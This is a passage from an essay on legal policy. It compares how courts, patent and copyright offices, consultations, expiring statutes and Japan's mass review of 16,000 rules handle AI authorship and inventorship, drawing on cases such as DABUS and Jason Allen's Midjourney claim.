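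Better evidence about AI would not settle whether a machine should ever get the credit for a work, because that is a choice about values. Most publishers refuse to list an AI tool as an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The Leiden Declaration, as The Next Web summarises it, tells mathematicians to refuse authorship to AI systems and to stay personally responsible for the correctness of their results. Some mathematicians would not sign because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof can deserve to be its author. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the declaration's position as a political statement and concedes that it does not follow logically from the idea of an author. These mathematicians understand the systems and the proofs far better than a judge would, but still disagree. Evidence can show a court what each person did,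 but the judges who left the question of machine credit to legislators were right to think that hearing more about DABUS would not have helped.

### What mixed works have taught

How much a person must contribute, by contrast, depends on facts, which judges and officials have been collecting. The US Copyright Office has dealt with thousands of works that people made with AI in different ways, and Chinese courts have compared plaintiffs who revised their prompts with those who did not.

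Sherwin's argument works much better here than in the patent cases. A judge who reads several of these decisions learns that the same prompt can produce different pictures, that some tools let a user fix part of an image while changing the rest, and that old drafts are better evidence than a reconstruction made for the lawsuit. She could not have learned all of that from any single case. Both Schauer and Sherwin advise courts to treat early rules as provisional until they have seen a good number of cases, and China's highest court took a similar approach in September 2026 when it declined to say whether copyright can protect AI output.

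This experience covers only people who admitted using AI and a few who were caught. Once an office publishes what it looks for, applicants also learn how to describe their work, so later files may reflect the guidance more than how artists behave. The experience also accumulates slowly. Allen still had no judgment more than four years after he applied to register his picture.

The largest gap is in patents. Copyright applicants in the United States must disclose AI-generated material, so Copyright Office officials see many works combining human and AI contributions that nobody will ever litigate. Patent offices rarely ask how an applicant made an invention. Courts in Britain and the United States have therefore heard a great deal about one machine that supposedly invented without human help, but very little about cases like a chemist picking a molecule from an AI system's list.

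## Is deciding case by case better than the alternatives?

Judges learned little about AI from Thaler's cases, but that counts against deciding case by case only if lawmakers would have learned more by another method. Courts have an advantage when the answer depends on how a particular person used a particular tool, because judges look closely at one dispute and need not settle the next. They are a poor choice when thousands of people need an answer before they act, because judges can rule only after somebody has sued.

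### The argument for small steps

Cass Sunstein (1999), in *One case at a time*, gave the best-known defence of this method, which he calls minimalism. Minimalist judges settle the dispute before them and leave other questions undecided where they can. His opening example is a US Supreme Court ruling on physician-assisted suicide. Justice O'Connor, one of the five who signed the main opinion, wrote separately that the Court had rejected only a general right to suicide. It had not decided whether a competent patient in great suffering and close to death might have a narrower right. By Sunstein's count, a majority of the justices agreed to leave that question open, although the press widely reported that the Court had found no right to physician-assisted suicide.

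Sunstein favors deciding case by case because judges know their knowledge is limited, cannot foresee every consequence of a ruling, and should leave legislatures room to debate. Sunstein (1996), in *The Supreme Court 1995 Term Foreword*, had already argued that judges who give the narrowest reason that supports their decision spend less effort on it and make fewer and smaller mistakes. He distinguishes narrow rulings, which cover only cases like the one in court, from shallow ones, which take no side in deeper arguments of principle. The UK's DABUS judgment was shallow in this sense. Lord Kitchin relied on the Patents Act's ownership rules, so judges who disagree about whether machines can be creative could both have signed it.

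The argument for deciding case by case is stronger for AI than for most subjects, because the facts change quickly. Suppose Judge Martinez decides only that Jason Allen's 624 Midjourney prompts did not make him an author. An artist who uses a 2026 editing model could then argue that her case is different, and the next judge could agree without overruling anyone. If Congress had written that prompts never create authorship, she would need Congress to amend the law.

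Real disputes also bring up facts that a drafter might miss. An official writing a rule on AI pictures in 2023 would probably not have asked whether users can reproduce their results. Chinese judges had to consider that question, and later judges can avoid the butterfly chair court's doubtful conclusion.

Sunstein was writing about constitutional rulings, which an ordinary statute cannot overturn, so part of his argument carries over only weakly. If British judges misread the Patents Act, Parliament can replace their reading at any time. His point about ignorance still applies in full. Sykes (2015) observes in *Minimalism and Its Limits* that the modern case for minimalism rests mainly on such practical grounds, especially judges' limited ability to assess the consequences of a decision.

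Rulings are also harder to correct than the theory suggests. The Aerotel test, for example, lasted in Britain from 2006 until 2026. Judges can correct a mistake only when somebody pays to bring the right case to a high enough court, and applicants who can name a human inventor have little reason to do so.

Sunstein (2005) writes in *Testing Minimalism* that minimalist judges tend to prefer the problems caused by uncertainty to the risk of settling a hard question too early. But most of those problems fall on others, including the chemist with fifty molecules and the company that must decide whether to spend years testing one.

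### What a rule written in advance is worth

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares who bears the costs of rules and standards, and when. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, is set before people act, while the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, is set afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to gather the facts and settle the details first. Standards cost more to use, because each person, and then each judge, has to work out what the law requires. Kaplow adds that people who can cheaply find out what the law requires are more likely to follow it.

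Invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose a detailed rule on AI authorship costs 100 to write and 1 to apply in each dispute, while an open standard costs 10 to write and 5 to apply. After n disputes,

rule = 100 + n

standard = 10 + 5n

The rule and the standard cost the same when 4n = 90, or n = 22.5. After 22 disputes, the rule has cost 122 and the standard 120. After 23, the rule has cost 123 and the standard 125, and the rule remains cheaper from then on.

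Now suppose that AI progress forces lawmakers to rewrite the rule every three years, at 100 each time, while the standard's wording survives because a phrase such as "intellectual input" can cover tools that its drafters never imagined. Over twelve years the rule costs 400 to write, and it becomes cheaper than the standard only from the 98th dispute. That is about eight disputes a year, compared with two if the rule never needs rewriting. If the rule lasts only eighteen months, the break-even point rises to 198 disputes, or more than sixteen a year.

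| Disputes in twelve years | Open standard | Rule written once | Rule rewritten every three years | Rule rewritten every eighteen months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 310 | 160 | 460 | 860 |
| 120 | 610 | 220 | 520 | 920 |
| 240 | 1,210 | 340 | 640 | 1,040 |

Three years may be an overestimate. Japan's parliament passed the AI promotion act in May 2025. According to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, a government panel outlined a bill to amend it eighteen months later. The government adopted a basic plan under the act in December 2025 and drafted a revision about six months later because AI had advanced so fast (Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*). The US patent office replaced its inventorship guidance after 21 months, though a change of president explains that better than a change in technology. Plans and guidance are also easier to rewrite than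 statutes.

The calculation is unfair to courts because judges can rely on earlier rulings. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) includes precedent in its account of how legal commands evolve. Suppose that after ten rulings the cost of applying the standard falls from 5 to 2, because lawyers can look up similar cases. The rule then becomes cheaper only from the 61st dispute. But a new kind of tool can make the old rulings less useful, just as it can make an old rule out of date, and the cost then rises again.

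The calculation also understates the value of rules because it counts only disputes, whereas Kaplow includes everyone who has to decide how to behave. Very few people have litigated over AI inventors, but every laboratory that uses AI has to decide whom to name on its patents. If each of those decisions needs a lawyer, the rule can save more in legal fees than it costs to make, even if nobody sues.

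A shortage of disputes can mean that a rule works well or that nobody needs it. Goldstein and Holman want Congress to rewrite the definition of an inventor before disputes arise. Ukraine's special right in AI output, which no court appears to have applied, shows the risk of writing a rule that nobody needs. Whether such laws are worth enacting depends on how many people would act differently because of them, which nobody has measured.

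Courts can announce rules and legislatures can enact standards, so choosing between a rule and a standard is only partly a choice between institutions. Judges, for example, stated the rule that an inventor must be human. That rule was easy to adopt because the patent system already assumed it. It applies to every application and does not become outdated as AI improves. But how much a person must contribute depends on what the tools can do, so a detailed rule would need frequent rewriting. An open standard that judges develop case by case is probably the better choice for now.

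### A ruling that left the next case open

In June 2025, Japan's patent advisers considered whether to rely on case-by-case rulings or a statute for patented online services that companies run from servers abroad. In a paper for the patent subcommittee, the Japan Patent Office wrote that the Supreme Court's judgment on Dwango and FC2 decided only that dispute, so companies with other arrangements still could not predict the outcome. The office said that building up enough rulings to settle the law could take a long time, and it wanted to keep working on a statute without a pause. Several subcommittee members had agreed.

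The office proposed three conditions for treating a partly foreign service as use in Japan. The invention's technical effect must appear directly in Japan, the patent owner must feel an economic effect there, and some part of the invention must operate there. The subcommittee was to discuss the last condition later.

The office tested the first two with hypothetical cases. A patented way of displaying readable comments over a video would qualify even if the main processing happened on a foreign server, because viewers in Japan see the result. A patented way of cooling servers would not qualify if the servers were abroad, because Japanese users would notice only that the service ran reliably. A service that uses another country's language and currency and has only a handful of users in Japan would normally have no economic effect there.

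In this way, drafters can address situations that nobody has litigated and borrow from outside the case law. For the economic condition, the office pointed to a 2001 World Intellectual Property Organization recommendation on trade marks used online, which covers factors such as language and currency. The weakness is that the drafters choose the examples, and a defendant's lawyer would quickly think of a service that fits none of them, such as one with a few unusually profitable Japanese users.

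Legislation can also be slow. A year after the office warned about waiting for case law, the subcommittee had settled for an explanatory document, and companies still had only the Supreme Court's ruling to rely on.

In the same paper, the office was more patient about AI inventors. It wrote that AI was advancing remarkably and that users' needs and other countries' positions were changing daily, so it wanted another year of research before the subcommittee discussed concrete measures. The two positions are consistent because a server's location raises much the same legal question each year, so a rule about it would last, while a rule on how much a researcher must do alongside an AI system might become outdated.

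### Guidance, consultations, studies and expiry dates

A patent or copyright office can issue guidance within months and revise it without waiting for a new statute or judgment, as the US patent office did on inventorship. Applicants learn the office's position before they file, though courts need not follow it. The ease of revision that lets an office correct mistakes also lets it abandon a good test for political reasons.

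Far more people can take part in a public consultation than in a lawsuit. The US Copyright Office received thousands of comments on AI, while a court usually hears only from the parties. But people choose whether to respond to a consultation, and nobody cross-examines them, so a company can predict that a rule would ruin it without showing its accounts. Consultation also doesn't guarantee a decision, as Britain's consultation on computer-generated works showed.

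Commissioned studies let a government hear from people who would never sue or write in, but the answers depend on whom the researchers ask. The Japan Patent Office told its subcommittee that about 71% of answers to its first survey favoured patents for inventions in which people play a smaller part as AI spreads. The respondents were companies and research bodies that use AI and might own such patents. Although there were only 11 interviews for the 2026 study, they were more useful because they showed disagreement between industries.

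Legislators who expect a rule to become outdated can make it expire unless somebody renews it. American copyright law does this with exemptions to its general ban on breaking digital locks, the software that stops people copying films or games. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, decides which uses to exempt until the next round. In 2012 the Librarian let the exemption for unlocking newly bought mobile phones lapse. Customers protested, and Congress restored it by statute in 2014.

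An expiry date on a rule about AI authorship would force officials to look at new tools on a known day, even if nobody had sued. Artists and software companies would also know when their rights might change. Copyright lasts for decades, so lawmakers would have to let works made under the old rule keep their protection. Anyone buying a picture would then need to know which year's rule applied to it.

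### Sixteen thousand rules at once

Japan has begun a more ambitious effort to find legal obstacles to AI. Ziegler (2026), in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*, reported on 5 December that the government wants to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules so that people can use AI more widely. The review doesn't depend on lawsuits, so officials can look for obstacles in fields where no dispute has arisen.

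The plan took shape in June, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised in a speech to rethink rules across ministries on the assumption that people use AI (*規制改革推進会議*, 2026). To speed up changes, she wanted officials to run trials earlier, set deadlines in advance and make more use of sandboxes, which let companies test a product under relaxed rules for a limited time. She gave the example of walking robots controlled by AI, which companies have little reason to invest in because existing traffic rules restrict even trials on pavements.

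A sandbox can supply better evidence than any other method here. A court examines what one robot did after it has knocked someone over, and a consultation collects opinions about what robots might do. A sandbox trial shows how often robots fall, on which surfaces, and how pedestrians react. Authorship disputes are over which human choices should count, which no trial can measure.

Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara warned in July that reforms might not keep up with AI unless ministers carried them out in time (Prime Minister's Office, *デジタル行財政改革会議*, 2026). On 22 October he chaired the first meeting of a council to lead the reforms. He asked ministers for reform principles by the end of the year and told them to re-check an earlier review of rules that assume people do things without computers (Prime Minister's Office, *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議*, 2026).

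The council had little time to listen. 日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site, reports that the meeting lasted 30 minutes and that companies had until 30 October to describe rules that held them back. Its article *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026) records that nine outside experts spoke. Ministers also gave reports, so the experts can have averaged no more than about three minutes each. The council published the minutes, so outsiders can at least check who asked for what.

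Among other things, the experts asked for clarification of who is bound when an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, makes a contract. This question resembles the one in the DABUS cases, because a machine does something the law expects of a person and somebody has to bear the legal consequences. A court could not consider it until a buyer or seller refused to honour such a contract.

A government reviewing 16,000 texts can give each one only brief attention. At one hour per text, a figure chosen for illustration, the review would take one official about eight years, and a government could easily divide that work among its staff. In an hour, an official could find a clause that requires a paper form, but could not decide whether "inventor" should cover a chemist who picked a molecule from a list.

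The earlier review shows how unevenly such projects spread. *自治体のアナログ規制見直し、着手済みは34％ 町村は58％が「未定」* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that 615 of Japan's 1,788 local governments, or 34%, had started or finished reviewing their own non-digital rules, up from 23% a year before. All 47 prefectures had begun, but 540 of the 926 towns and villages had no definite plan. A deadline from Tokyo won't give small places the staff they lack for this work.

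A separate advisory council on regulatory reform is also looking at rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles and expects to finish its recommendations around May 2027 (News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*). Ministers asked both councils to remove obstacles for companies, which shapes what they will find, because people whom a rule protects have less reason to report it as an obstacle. However, Kihara put stronger AI governance on his council's agenda for the new year.

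### How the methods compare

| Method | Speed | Evidence | Who is heard | Ease of correction | Democratic authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Years per case | Detailed, on one dispute; an opponent can test it | The parties, sometimes others with permission | Hard without a new case, unless the legislature steps in | Indirect; judges apply statutes |
| Office guidance | Months | The office's own files, plus any comments it invites | Applicants, and anyone who comments | Easy | Weak; courts can ignore it |
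| Public consultation | Months, often with no decision at the end | Broad but untested | Whoever chooses to respond | Easy, since it decides nothing | Depends on who acts on the results |
| Commissioned studies | About a year each in Japan | As good as the sample | People the researchers choose | Easy, with another study | None of their own |
| Expiring statutes | Slow to pass, then reviewed on a fixed date | Fresh evidence at each renewal | Whoever lobbies or testifies | Automatic if nobody renews them | Strong |
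| Japan's mass review | Deadlines set in advance | Thin for each rule, better where there are trials | Ministries, invited experts, companies | Ministries can change their own orders; statutes need parliament | Strong for statutes, weaker for orders |

Some of these methods work better together. A legislature can settle who may be an inventor or author, an office can publish worked examples and update them on a fixed date, and judges can decide the disputes that the examples do not fit. The United States already has most of this arrangement in copyright, but it lacks a judgment on whether the Copyright Office is drawing the line on authorship in the right place.

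Courts still have two advantages over the other methods. They can make people prove what they say, as Chinese judges did when they rejected Zhou's re-creation of the cat pendant as proof. A consultation might have recorded the same account as one creator's experience. Judges also have to give the parties an answer, whereas ministers and patent offices can postpone one, as they have in London and Tokyo. Judge Martinez can keep his ruling narrow, but he has to decide whether the Copyright Office was entitled to refuse Allen's picture.
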